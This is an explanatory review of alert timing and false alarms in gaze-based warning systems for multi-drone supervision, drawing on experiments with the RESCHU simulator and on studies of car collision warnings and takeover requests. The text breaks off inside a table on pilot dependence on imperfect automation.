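Even a very good detector can produce mostly unneeded alerts. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because car collisions are so rare, the probability of one given an alarm can be quite low, even if the system catches nearly all real dangers and seldom reacts to harmless ones.

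The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Let b be the base rate, or the share of threats that would end in damage without an alert, h the share of those that the system flags, and f the share of all other threats that it flags. Then

share of alerts that are needed = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a system flags 99% of the threats that need an alert and 1% of those that don't. If half of all threats need an alert, 99% of its alerts are needed. If one threat in 1,000 needs an alert, only 9% of its alerts are needed, even though its error rates are the same.

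Skilled operators miss fewer threats, so a larger share of alerts interrupts them needlessly. A model that works well for students in a busy simulation could therefore irritate professionals on a quiet shift.

An operator who receives an alert sees only the alert, not the detector's hit rate. *Conditional probabilities, relative operating characteristics, and relative operating levels* (1999), a paper on forecasts and warnings, similarly notes that an ROC curve gives the share of events that a warning preceded, but that users also benefit from knowing how likely the event is once a warning has arrived.

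Frequent updates also increase unneeded alerts. The overload model makes about 80 predictions during a 40-second threat, and a single prediction above the threshold starts an alert. If each prediction had an independent 0.5% chance of causing an unneeded alert, about a third of harmless threats would cause one. Successive predictions are very similar, so the real increase would be smaller, but designers should still measure unneeded alerts per threat or per hour rather than per prediction.

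### An early alert against a late one

In an invented example, a drone operator faces 100 threats and would fail to deal with 10 of them without help. An early alert flags 9 of those 10, but also 27 of the other 90. A late alert flags 8 of the 10 and only 9 of the other 90. When the operator needs help and gets an alert, the early alert saves the drone 95% of the time and the late alert 85%.

| | Early alert | Late alert |
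|---|---|---|
| Needed alerts | 9 | 8 |
| Unneeded alerts | 27 | 9 |
| Share of alerts that are needed | 25% | 47% |
| Rescue rate | 95% | 85% |
| Damage incidents prevented | 8.55 | 6.8 |

The early alert prevents 1.75 more incidents but causes 18 more unneeded interruptions, so it is better if one incident is worse than about 10 interruptions (18 / 1.75 = 10.3). Most people would accept ten unneeded flashing circles to save a real drone, so on these figures the early alert is usually the better choice.

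The late alert produces fewer unneeded alerts partly because the software has had more time to observe the threat and the operator, and not only because its threshold is stricter. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an early detector strict enough to flag only 9 of the 90 harmless threats would catch about 7 of the 10 harmful ones, while the late alert catches 8.

The result changes if operators get annoyed and start to ignore the early alerts. The early alert prevents only 6.3 incidents if its rescue rate falls from 95% to 70%. The late alert then prevents more damage with fewer interruptions, so it is better no matter how damage is weighed against interruptions. The early alert prevents less damage than the late one once its rescue rate drops below about 76%.

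The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the operator would miss only 10 out of 1,000 threats, and both alerts flag the same percentages as before. The early alert still prevents 1.75 more incidents, but it now causes 198 extra interruptions. The early alert is therefore justified only if an incident is worse than about 113 interruptions.

Designers can also warn at both times. Hansman describes a terrain-warning system for aircraft that gives a caution about 45 seconds ahead and an urgent order to pull up at about 22 seconds. Jones also proposes two alerts for cars, an unobtrusive early one that prepares the driver and a forceful later one. In the decision rule, a quieter alert has a lower c, which justifies a lower threshold. But an operator is more likely to overlook it, so r(t) may be lower too.

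### False alarms in RESCHU

Gartenberg and colleagues don't report how many threats in RESCHU would have disappeared without any action, but the rules of the task give an estimate for any lead time. If each hazard is equally likely to move, the share of threats that disappear within t seconds is about

1 − (17/18)^(t/4)

This gives a 44% chance that a threat disappears within 41 seconds and a 32% chance that it disappears within 27 seconds, the rounded average lead times of the hazard-triggered and predictive alerts. Out of 100 threats that are 41 seconds away, about 18 would disappear in the first 14 seconds, before a predictive alert was due. Another 26 would disappear after that, and 56 would remain until the drone reached the hazard. Waiting for the predictive alert therefore avoids fewer than half of the false alarms caused by moving hazards.

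These are estimates from the rules, not measurements. They assume every hazard has the same chance of moving, which the task description suggests but doesn't state. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because lead times vary around the average and the formula's curve flattens at longer times.

The same calculation shows how certain any prediction can be. Even if an operator has fallen asleep, the probability of damage can't be above 56% with 41 seconds left, because the hazard may move. The limit is 68% at 27 seconds and 87% at 10 seconds. If designers set the threshold at 80%, no alert could come with more than about 16 seconds left, however closely the software tracked the operator's eyes.

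A stationary hazard, such as a mountain or a permanent no-fly zone, would cause no false alarms of this type, so the only benefit of waiting would be fewer unnecessary alerts. The case for late alerts is therefore probably stronger in RESCHU than for many real hazards.

### What the theory needs from experiments

We can't derive r(t) from theory, because it depends on how quickly real operators notice an alert, understand it and act. It is also hard to measure, because the record doesn't show which drones the operator would have saved without an alert.

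An experimenter could estimate p and r(t) by withholding some alerts at random. Suppose the model flags 200 threats, and the software shows the alert for only half of them. If 50 of the 100 drones without an alert enter the hazard, p is about 50% for flagged threats. If only 10 of the 100 drones with an alert do, alerts have prevented about 40 of 50 incidents, so r(t) is about 80%. Repeating this with different alert times would give the whole r(t) curve. Outside a simulator, withholding an alert could lead to the loss of a real drone.

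Designers also need to measure how unneeded alerts change behaviour. Jones expects drivers to lose trust in a system that gives too many of them and to start ignoring its warnings, which moves its SOC curve toward the diagonal. The threshold then affects r(t), although the basic rule treats the two as independent. A designer who measures r(t) with a few well-chosen alerts and then lowers the threshold to catch more threats may find that every alert has become less effective.

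Operators may also react differently to the two kinds of unneeded alert. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which occur at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to a situation that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver doesn't. When a hazard on a drone's course flashes, the operator can see why, even if the alert is unneeded. If such alerts harm trust less than inexplicable ones, the rule needs a separate value of c for each kind.

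Winder and Kuchar add a category called the improper alert, which is any alert the operator considers wrong, perhaps because it came too early or too late, even if it was necessary and prevented damage. They point out that repeated improper alerts can make operators less likely to follow later alerts, and that designers usually discover improper alerts only by trial and error with users.

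## Experiments comparing damage with and without predictive alerts

Breslow and colleagues tested whether predictive alerts prevent damage by having people supervise drones in RESCHU with and without alerts from their finished overload model. The damage rate with the alerts was half the rate without them.

It's hard to know how reliable this result is, because the paper's abstract doesn't give the number of participants, session length, damage count or statistical test. It also doesn't define the damage rate, which could mean incidents per session or the share of threats that ended in damage. If operators averaged four incidents without alerts and two with them, the difference could well be luck with five people in each group, but would be convincing with thirty.

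Comparing predictive alerts with no alerts cannot show which feature of the alerts prevents damage. An alert is conspicuous, appears in the right place, and is timed by the model's prediction, and any of these could be responsible. Flashing every hazard on a drone's course, without a model, might have prevented just as much damage.

### The right hazard against a random one

Gartenberg and colleagues isolated one of these elements, the location of the flash. In their first experiment, the same model predicted damage for two groups of students. When it did, one group saw the threatening hazard flash, while the other saw a flash on one of the eighteen hazards chosen at random, which was the wrong one about 17 times out of 18. Both groups got roughly the same number of flashes, at similar points as a threat developed.

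The researchers recruited 29 students and analysed data from 22, excluding seven because of eye-tracking problems. Each student practised with the type of alert they would have in the experiment, then did two ten-minute sessions with a short break between them.

Students whose alerts were on the right hazard averaged 1.86 damage incidents, 53% fewer than the 3.95 for those with random alerts, a statistically significant difference (p < .05). These appear to be averages per session, which would mean a drone flew into a hazard about every five and a half minutes in the first group and every two and a half in the second. Damage didn't change significantly from the first session to the second.

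The paper gives no margin of error for the difference, but its test statistic (F = 6.89, with 20 degrees of freedom) implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.8 incidents. So flashing the right hazard probably does matter, but the experiment can't show whether the effect is small or large.

Groups of students can also differ a lot even when they get the same kind of alerts. In the researchers' second experiment, on the timing of alerts, a new group with the same predictive alerts averaged 3.77 incidents. That was almost two more than the predictive-alert group in the first experiment, and nearly as many as the random-alert group. The task and procedure were the same, so the difference between the two predictive-alert groups came from the people or from chance.

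### From the flash to the course change

The eye tracker and the mouse recorded what the students did between the start of a flash and its end.

| | Right hazard flashes | Random hazard flashes |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the flashing hazard | 60.55% | 25.21% |
| Average time to respond to the alert | 3.79 s | 4.78 s |
| Looked at the threatened drone, its hazard or its target | 88.83% | 82.73% |
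| Removed the danger after that look | 96.75% | 86.57% |

The differences in the first and last rows were statistically significant. The differences in response time and in the third row were not, though the third-row difference was close (p = .07).

Gartenberg and colleagues take the first and last rows as signs that students trusted the correct alerts more. That is plausible, but the first row overstates the difference in trust, because a hazard on a drone's course attracts attention even when it isn't flashing. The operator has to steer around it, while a random hazard is usually irrelevant. To measure trust, the researchers would need to know how often students look at each kind of hazard when nothing flashes.

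In 28% of cases, students with correct alerts looked at the drone or its target but never directly at the flashing hazard. They may have seen the flash in their peripheral vision or turned to that drone for some other reason.

About 86% of correct alerts and 72% of random ones ended with the danger removed (the product of the last two rows), which leaves 14% and 28% unresolved. This twofold difference fits the damage figures well. If every unresolved alert ended in damage, both groups must have had 13 or 14 alerts per session, or about one every 45 seconds. This is a rough estimate because the paper doesn't report the number of alerts, but it agrees with the researchers' statement that the two groups got about equally many.

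More of the gap arose after students looked at a threatened drone than before. If the random group had looked at threatened drones as often as the other group, but still acted on only 86.57% of those it looked at, it would have resolved about 77% of threats, which would have closed just over a third of the gap. One explanation is that people look at drones and targets for many reasons. A student checking whether drone 3 has reached its target may not notice a hazard on its route, and a flash on that hazard makes it much harder to overlook.

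The researchers also sorted the damage incidents into three types. In a noticing error, the student never looked at the threatened drone. In a time-out error, the student looked too late to act. In a delay error, the student looked in time but did something else first and returned too late. The mix of types didn't differ significantly between the groups. Gartenberg and colleagues expected this, because the flashes came at the same moments in both groups. But only 18 of the 22 students had any damage to classify, and with so few people the study could have missed even a sizeable difference.

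### What each comparison isolates

The 53% difference was measured against random alerts and can't be treated as a difference from no alerts, because random alerts may themselves change behaviour. They draw attention to a place where nothing is wrong, while the real danger is usually somewhere else. The flashing stops only when the operator removes that danger or it ends in damage. Steering a drone away from the flashing circle therefore usually achieves nothing, and operators may learn to ignore flashes altogether.

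Randomly placed alerts might also help, because the software flashed a hazard only when the model predicted damage. Even a misplaced flash meant that some drone was probably in trouble, and an operator who realized this could treat any flash as a signal to check the whole map.

Comparing correct alerts with random ones can overstate or understate how many incidents the correct alerts prevent. In an invented example, operators average three incidents with no alerts, four with random alerts and two with correct alerts. Correct alerts halve the number of incidents compared with random alerts, but they prevent only a third of the incidents that occur with no alerts. If operators instead averaged five incidents with no alerts, correct alerts would prevent 60% of them.

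Correct alerts roughly halved damage in both tests, compared with no alerts in one and random alerts in the other. If both results held for the same people, damage would be about the same with random alerts as with none. But the two groups of students differ too much to combine the results this way. Both tests also come from one team, since all four people who wrote the paper with the no-alert test helped write the other. A replication by an independent laboratory would add more than another comparison by the same team.

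Each possible control group answers a different question:

| What the control group gets | What differs from predictive alerts | What a difference in damage would show |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | Everything about the alerts | Whether the whole system helps |
| Flash on a random hazard at the same moments | Location | Whether the flash has to be in the right place |
| Flash on the right hazard as soon as the threat exists | Timing | Whether it helps to wait for a prediction |
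| Flash on the right hazard at a fixed time before contact | Use of the operator's gaze | Whether the eye tracker helps |

Breslow and colleagues ran the first comparison. Gartenberg and colleagues ran the second and, in their later experiment, the third. They didn't run the fourth. In that comparison, a timer set to 27 seconds would match the average lead time of the predictive alerts.

The last two comparisons need far more participants, because the groups would probably differ less. If the 22 students in the first Gartenberg experiment were split equally, their results imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 incidents between people. With that spread, an experiment needs about 15 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two incidents, about 55 for one incident, and about 220 for half an incident.

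Gartenberg and colleagues also don't report how many targets each group engaged, though engaging targets was the students' other goal. If correct alerts made students more cautious about opening photographs, some of the reduction in damage could have come from engaging fewer targets.

### Cues for missed events in a command centre

RESCHU fits on one screen, and Jei and colleagues wanted to know whether gaze-based help also works in a setting closer to a military command centre, with three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table. *Development and Evaluation of an Assistant System to Aid Monitoring Behavior* (Fortmann and Mengeringhausen, 2014) describes an earlier system that also used visual cues to help a supervisor of several drones with monitoring. According to Jei and colleagues, it was the only previous real-time system of this kind in a military scenario.

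In the new experiment's convoy mission, the three simulated operators each used one drone to search the route for missile sites, and the participant could stop the convoy, change its route or send the drones elsewhere. Each of the 25 participants did the task once with cues and once without. Twice in each trial, the experimenters called the participant away to do another task, then brought them back when they had to make a decision about the convoy.

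The software showed a cue when the participant hadn't looked at a critical change within three seconds. Some of these changes, such as the convoy entering the range of a missile site, left time to prevent harm. Others, such as the destruction of a drone, were damage that had already happened, though a cue could still help the participant respond by sending another drone to cover the gap.

The researchers scored each trial out of 100, with 50% for the convoy's remaining health, 35% for completion time, and 15% for the number of late strikes reported. Scores were significantly higher with cues (p = .013), but only among participants who did the trial without cues first (p < .001). Those who started with cues did about equally well in both trials (p = .770).

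Practice may not explain the whole of this pattern. Suppose the cues add 8 points and practice adds another 8 in the second trial. People who get the cues second gain 16 points, because both effects raise their scores. People who get them first lose the cues just as they gain the practice, so their scores stay level. The difference between scores with and without cues is therefore 16 points in one group and 0 in the other, and the average, 8 points, is the effect of the cues. If cues and practice help about equally, we should expect results to depend on order much as they did in the experiment.

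This reasoning assumes that practice helps equally in both orders. It would fail if, for example, the cues helped only people who already knew the task, or taught habits that carried over into the later trial without cues. Jei and colleagues think the first is possible and call for an experiment in which each person works under only one condition, which would settle the matter.

It is also unclear how the cues worked, since 88% of participants reported not noticing them. The researchers suggest that people can act on information they haven't consciously registered. A simpler explanation is that participants read the messages but took them for a normal part of the display. One participant recalled checking the map after a message about a destroyed drone, to see whether the loss left a critical area uncovered. The cues didn't significantly shorten the time participants took to make their first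 decision after an interruption, so there is no sign they helped people resume the task faster.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether alerts prevent damage. Jei and colleagues don't report the three parts of the score separately, so faster completion could account for some of the improvement. The convoy's health fell under enemy fire, but also when the convoy stood still for too long, so it doesn't measure damage alone. A participant who stopped the convoy outside a danger zone could therefore lose points for it.

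The eye-tracking data are weak evidence that the convoy took less damage with cues. Participants spent a median of 13 seconds looking at its health bar with cues and 19 seconds without them. The researchers suggest that participants looked at the bar less because the convoy's health fell less often. But only two of the sixteen gaze measures they compared differed significantly, both for the health bar, and about one would be expected to differ significantly by chance even if the cues had no effect.

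### A ground station with four new features

In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) tested a system that combined gaze-based advice with simpler visual aids. Thirty volunteers (average age 23) supervised six simulated drones that flew their own routes. Whenever a drone entered a mission zone, the operator had to look for a target in a photograph and press one of two buttons before the drone left. A ten-minute session had 170 of these missions.

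Each volunteer used a conventional ground station and an adaptive one, which had four added features:

- A bar on the map showing each drone's remaining mission time turned red when five seconds or less were left.
- An algorithm picked the drone that the operator should deal with first, using the state of the missions and the operator's gaze.
- The drone's control panel changed colour together with the bar.
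- The control panel showed the remaining time as a number.

Only the second feature used gaze data. The colour changes depended on the time left, not on the operator, so they were more like the timer described above than like predictive alerts.

The algorithm also put the missions in a sensible order, which an alert can't do, using each operator's average time per mission, measured during practice. An operator who needs three seconds per mission can't save a drone with two seconds left, and starting with it could also mean losing a second drone that has four seconds left. An ordinary alert about the first drone would therefore send the operator to the wrong one. If the drones have four and seven seconds left, the operator can save both, but only by starting with the more urgent one.

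With the adaptive station, operators took 2.93 seconds per mission instead of 3.20. They completed 97.3% of missions, up from 95.4%, and got 90.4% right, up from 88.4%. All three differences were statistically significant. Operators failed to complete between four and five missions, down from about eight.

About 12 missions per session ended with a wrong answer under both systems, so the new features seem to have helped operators reach more photographs in time without changing how accurately they read them. Missed deadlines are relevant to overload because they are failures to act in time. But the simulated drones faced no hazards and couldn't be damaged, so the study can't show how many damage incidents such a system would prevent.

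Lim and colleagues tested all four features together, so their experiment also can't show what the gaze data contributed. The volunteers' ratings suggest that the simple aids helped most. On a scale where 0 meant irrelevant and 1 a little helpful, they rated the colour-changing panel 1.27 on average, the countdown 0.90, the gaze-based choice of drone 0.40 and the red bar on the map 0.37. People may not notice everything that helps them, but nothing in these results suggests that the gaze-based feature was the main reason for the improvement.

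The researchers also claim that the adaptive station reduced workload, but their evidence is mixed. Operators' pupils were about 3% smaller, which can indicate less mental effort, but the adaptive station also changed the screen colours, and pupils respond to light. The researchers had predicted slower eye movements, but they were 9% faster. Fan-out rose from 3.0 to 3.3, but the researchers calculated it by dividing the time available for missions by the time operators needed, so it rises whenever operators work faster.

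Practice might also explain some of the gains. Lim and colleagues state in their results that each volunteer used the two stations in random order, but their description of the procedure puts the conventional station first and the adaptive one second. If everyone followed that sequence, they had ten more minutes of experience when they used the adaptive station, and practice alone could produce a saving as small as 0.27 seconds per mission.

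## Experiments on early and late alerts

Gartenberg and colleagues compared early and late alerts in their second experiment. They recruited 52 students and analysed data from 45, because the eye tracker failed or worked poorly for the other seven. All the students saw the right hazard flash, but one group had early alerts, triggered by the hazard, and the other had later, predictive alerts.

| | Hazard-triggered alerts | Predictive alerts |
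|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 40.92 s | 26.84 s |
| Damage incidents | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Looked at the threatened drone, its hazard or its target | 90.21% | 85.37% |
| Removed the danger after that look | 93.72% | 93.91% |
| Time from looking at the alert to acting | 7.31 s | 5.50 s |
| Times a student looked but dealt with something else first | 12.17 | 5.32 |

The differences in damage (p = .31) and in removing the danger were not statistically significant. The other four were.

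### Why the result doesn't prove equality

Students with predictive alerts averaged 1.07 more incidents than those with hazard-triggered alerts. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the two groups' performance as the same because the difference was not significant, but that only means chance could explain it. The test statistic (F = 1.04, with 43 degrees of freedom) implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 fewer incidents to 3.2 more. Within that range, predictive alerts could do anything from preventing about 40% of the damage that occurs with hazard-triggered alerts to more than doubling it.

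Differences between groups of students also make the comparison unreliable. The predictive-alert groups in the two experiments differed by 1.91 incidents, nearly twice the difference of 1.07 between the two groups with different alerts. This experiment had 22 or 23 students per group. If people varied as much as in the second experiment, researchers would need about 170 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.07.

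Damage also changed significantly between the first and second ten-minute sessions, and the change may have differed between the groups (p = .08). Gartenberg and colleagues don't give the averages for each session, so it is unclear whether practice narrowed or widened the gap.

Still, the result doesn't suggest that predictive alerts prevent more damage, because students with the simpler hazard-triggered alerts had slightly less. If predictive alerts don't prevent more, the main argument for them is that they interrupt the operator less often. The researchers didn't report how many alerts each group received, so the experiment can't show how large that advantage was.

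### Noticing, time-out and delay errors

The timing of the alerts seemed to change which kinds of errors students made. They never looked at the threatened drone (noticing errors), looked too late (time-out errors), or dealt with something else first (delay errors).

Gartenberg and colleagues predicted that early alerts would lead to more delay errors, and late alerts to more noticing and time-out errors. Among the 35 students who had any damage, delay errors made up a significantly larger share with hazard-triggered alerts. Noticing errors made up a larger share with predictive alerts, but the evidence was weaker (p = .07). Time-out errors didn't differ between the two alert types.

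The researchers explain the delay errors partly by failures of prospective memory, which is memory for things a person intends to do later. An operator who decides to come back to a drone has to remember to do so while working on something else. Poor planning could also cause these errors, if the operator remembers the drone but misjudges how long the other job will take.

However, these are shares of each group's errors, so they don't show that early alerts caused more delay errors in total. If delay errors made up half of the 3.77 incidents per student with predictive alerts and 70% of the 2.70 with hazard-triggered alerts, both groups would average about 1.9 delay errors per student. In that case, the early alerts would have prevented other errors without adding delay errors.

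The classification also depends on when the flashing starts, because the researchers based it on how students responded to the alert. For example, an operator might see a hazard with 35 seconds left, put it off, and never look again. This counts as a delay error if the hazard started flashing with 41 seconds left, but as a noticing error if it started with 27 seconds left. Part of the shift between error types could therefore come from how the errors were defined.

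### What operators did with the extra time

Students with early alerts had about 14 more seconds of warning. They took about as long as the other group to look at the alert, then 1.8 seconds longer to act. On average, they still acted with about 12 more seconds to spare.

They also put off threats more than twice as often, but this comparison has a similar problem. Hazard-triggered alerts come for every threat, which gives students more chances to put one off, so we can't tell from the counts whether they were more likely to postpone any particular threat.

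Postponing is often sensible. If drone 3 has 35 seconds left and drone 5 has 12, the operator should help drone 5 first. Even if all 2.70 incidents in the early group followed a postponement, nearly four out of five postponements did no harm, assuming both counts cover the same period.

The best argument for early alerts is that they leave time to recover from a delay. Suppose an operator has just opened a photograph and needs 25 seconds to find the ship in it. If the alert comes with 41 seconds left, the operator has 16 seconds after the search, which is enough to look at the map and add a waypoint, but only two if it comes with 27 seconds left. Early alerts also show several coming threats at once, which helps the operator decide what to do first.

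Late alerts interrupt less often and signal more clearly that the operator should act at once. A hazard-triggered alert can start with 10 seconds left or with 60, so the operator has to check how urgent it is. Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption*, found that people needed 3.8 seconds to restart a complex task after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions. If each interruption in RESCHU also added 1.9 seconds, ten extra ones would take up 19 seconds of a ten-minute session, or about 3%. Preventing even one damage incident would justify that delay, so the stronger objection to early alerts is that operators may stop paying attention to them. Students who used the alerts for only 20 minutes may not have had time to start ignoring them.

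Gartenberg and colleagues suggest late alerts for complex tasks that strain the operator's memory, and early alerts for simpler tasks where the main difficulty is noticing things. They also expect fewer delay errors from experienced operators, who understand the time limits better, and from people who face serious consequences for a mistake. Delay errors are the main weakness of early alerts, so both points favour early alerts for professionals.

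### Early and late collision warnings in cars

Experiments on driver warnings provide clearer evidence that lead time can matter. In *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002), 120 people drove a simulator behind a car that suddenly braked. Each driver went through this twice. Just as the car ahead started to brake, the driver began a distracting task, counting how often the digit 4 appeared on a display above the rear-view mirror. Other traffic made it difficult to steer around the car, so drivers had to brake.

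The early warning was timed for a driver who brakes fairly gently, and the late warning for one who brakes hard and so can start later. On average, the early warning came 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, and the late one 1.34 seconds after. Drivers collided in 45.5% of events with no warning, 22.5% with a late warning and 8.8% with an early one. All three rates differed significantly from one another.

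As in RESCHU, people reacted faster to late alerts. Drivers took 0.76 seconds to lift their foot off the accelerator after a late warning and 1.14 seconds after an early one. But the early warning came so much sooner that drivers who got it still lifted their foot 0.75 seconds earlier. Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers with late warnings had noticed the danger and begun to respond before the warning came. The same may be true in RESCHU, where an operator who has already seen a hazard needs less time to decide what to do when it flashes.

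Drivers given a late warning lifted their foot off the accelerator 2.10 seconds after the car ahead braked, on average, compared with 2.21 seconds without a warning. This difference wasn't significant, yet they had only half as many collisions, probably because late warnings helped the slowest drivers. Lee and colleagues grouped the events by how drivers responded. In the worst group, drivers took about three seconds to lift their foot, and 85% of the events ended in a collision. This group included 24 of the 77 events without a warning, but only 7 of the 80 with a late warning and 3 of the 79 with an early one. That supports the basic idea of predictive alerts, which is to help people who would otherwise respond too late.

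But a few seconds decide whether a driver crashes, while a RESCHU operator typically has much longer. If operators look at a predictive alert after about four seconds and act 5.5 seconds later, they still have about 17 seconds left. The driving result shows that warnings can come too late for slow responders, but not that 41 seconds is better than 27. Lee and colleagues' drivers also faced only one threat, so they had no reason to attend to another vehicle first. They received only three warnings in half an hour, all accurate, so they had little reason to find the early ones annoying.

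The University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes researchers who recommended a later warning to avoid annoyance, given after most attentive drivers would have braked but while there was still time to avoid a crash. This works like a predictive alert based on the average driver. Warnings can also be adapted to where the individual driver is looking. A US government Volpe Center document supports this with a study of 100 cars on real roads, in which drivers were inattentive to the road ahead in 13 of 14 collisions with a vehicle in front. However, when Lee and colleagues tested 20 more drivers without the distracting task, the early warning helped them too. A system that withholds warnings from people who seem attentive could lose some of that benefit.

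### Lead time when a car hands over control

Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. A driver who is watching a video needs time to put it aside, look at the road and understand what is happening. Taking over is more like the drone operator's situation than emergency braking is, because the driver can have many seconds to respond.

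*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. In the experiments it lists, researchers recommended lead times of 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers typically start to steer or brake after two or three seconds, but some need much longer, and averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments. A lead time based on the average driver would leave slower drivers in danger.

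Drivers also take longer when they have more time. In one experiment in the review (Wu and others, 2024), the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a lead time of 3 seconds to 3.47 seconds with a lead time of 11. Drivers used only 1.4 of the 8 extra seconds, similar to the RESCHU students, who used only 1.8 of their 14 extra seconds.

A faster response isn't necessarily better. Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time* analysed 51 studies and found that drivers who took over faster tended to brake or swerve harder and stay in their lane less steadily. More dangerous situations may explain both the speed and the rough driving. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the faster action after late alerts in RESCHU as an advantage in itself.

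Liang and colleagues propose that takeover quality improves as lead time increases, peaks, and then slowly declines. They base this curve on their reading of the literature and haven't fitted it to data. Their measure of quality also includes comfort and efficiency. Past the peak, they expect safety to remain high while drivers become less satisfied, so the curve is not evidence that very early requests cause crashes. One possible danger, which they take from Huang and Pitts (2022), is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

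They recommend adjusting the lead time to each driver by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the average buffer was 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A similar system for drones could warn an operator earlier when a photograph is open, to leave time to finish searching it. The overload model can't do this directly because it has no input for interaction time.

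The comparison with takeovers is limited. A drone operator may have several threats to deal with, some of which will disappear without any action, while a driver has one car that always needs the driver to take over. Gartenberg and colleagues warn that their findings on timing may apply only when several events happen in parallel.

### Two-stage alerts

Since early and late alerts seem to have different weaknesses, Gartenberg and colleagues suggest using both, though they didn't test this. An early alert would make the operator notice the threat, and a second alert at the critical moment would remind an operator who had put off responding.

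Their results suggest that the second alert would have to look or sound different. When students postponed a threat, the hazard kept flashing on the screen as a reminder, but some of them still failed to return in time. A change of colour or a new sound might work better than more flashing. Trafton, Altmann and Brock found in an experiment, reported in *Huh, what was I doing?*, that people returned to an interrupted task faster when a red arrow marked their last action than when the cursor's position was the only cue.

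The first alert should also be subtle enough that operators don't mistake it for the second. A design could colour a hazard as soon as it lay on a drone's course, and make it flash only if the overload model later predicted damage. The colour change would still work if the eye tracker lost track of the operator's gaze.

Tests on drivers give this idea some support. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004), in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*, had 40 people drive a simulator while using a voice-controlled email system. Half got a graded warning that grew stronger as the danger increased, and the others got a single warning only when the car ahead braked severely. When a collision threatened at the end of the last drive, three of the 20 drivers with graded warnings crashed, compared with seven of the 20 with single warnings. That difference could easily be chance (p = .144), but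 drivers with graded warnings also kept a significantly larger safety margin, mainly when the car ahead braked hard.

The graded system gave 21 warnings, against three from the single-stage system, and two thirds of the braking events needed no response. Even so, drivers with graded warnings were less likely to respond inappropriately to unneeded warnings, and in a second experiment people trusted graded warnings more. But the graded system also warned earlier, so the larger safety margin may have come from the extra time rather than the separate stages. To find out, researchers would have to compare the graded system with a single warning that came just as early.

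Two-stage alerts could also help when the lead time is long. According to *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers Under the Effect of Multi-stage Takeover*, some researchers recommend up to 60 seconds for planned takeovers, but drivers may then misjudge how urgent the situation is. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a three-stage request (information, warning, command) with 32 participants, who had to take control of an automated car before it left a motorway. They looked at the road and took over faster with the three-stage request than with a single-stage one, and reported more trust and less mental workload.

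The benefits were greatest for women and for drivers who didn't begin to take over until the command. Drivers who waited that long resemble the RESCHU students who looked at an alert and then turned to something else, so the result fits the idea that a later stage helps people who postpone acting. But a planned motorway exit involves no sudden danger, so the experiment can't show whether the extra stages prevent damage.

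The time between the first and second alerts may also matter. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, 32 drivers tried gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, and were best prepared to take over with the 5-second gap. That figure probably doesn't apply to drones, because an operator may need much longer than five seconds to finish with a photograph. An operator could also have a first alert for one drone and a second alert for another at the same time, and would have to tell them apart immediately.

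A direct test in RESCHU would give one group early alerts, another group late alerts and a third group both. The test should measure damage to all five drones, because a forceful reminder about drone 3 could save that drone while the operator forgets about drone 5.

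## Experiments on false alarms and how operators respond

Repeated false alarms change how operators respond to later alerts, including true ones. Designers usually set alert thresholds low because a miss seems worse than a false alarm, but that comparison doesn't include this effect.

### Compliance and reliance

The researcher Joachim Meyer divided dependence on an alert system into compliance and reliance. Operators comply when they respond to an alert by dropping other work and dealing with the threat. They rely on the system when they don't check for the threat unless an alert sounds, which leaves them more attention for other work.

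Many false alarms should reduce compliance, so that people respond to alerts late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They can still rely on the system's silence if it never misses a threat. Many misses should reduce this reliance and lead people to check for themselves again, though they can still trust an alert when it comes. On this theory, a designer who lowers the alert threshold loses some compliance and gains some reliance.

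Operators can also rely too much on an aid. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate complacency with the moment when an aid that has always worked first fails to give advice. With predictive alerts, silence doesn't mean there is no threat, because the model may have detected one and predicted that the operator would deal with it. An operator who takes silence as an all-clear will therefore lose time.

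### Pilots monitoring one simulated drone

Researchers at the University of Illinois tested Meyer's theory with a drone simulator. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots each fly one drone to a series of targets and inspect them with a camera. On the way, the pilots searched the ground for small camouflaged objects and watched gauges for system failures. Each pilot faced ten 30-second failures.

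One group had no alerts, and another had a sound that correctly announced every failure. A third group's system gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers called both imperfect systems 60% reliable and told pilots which type of error to expect.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
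|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground objects found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

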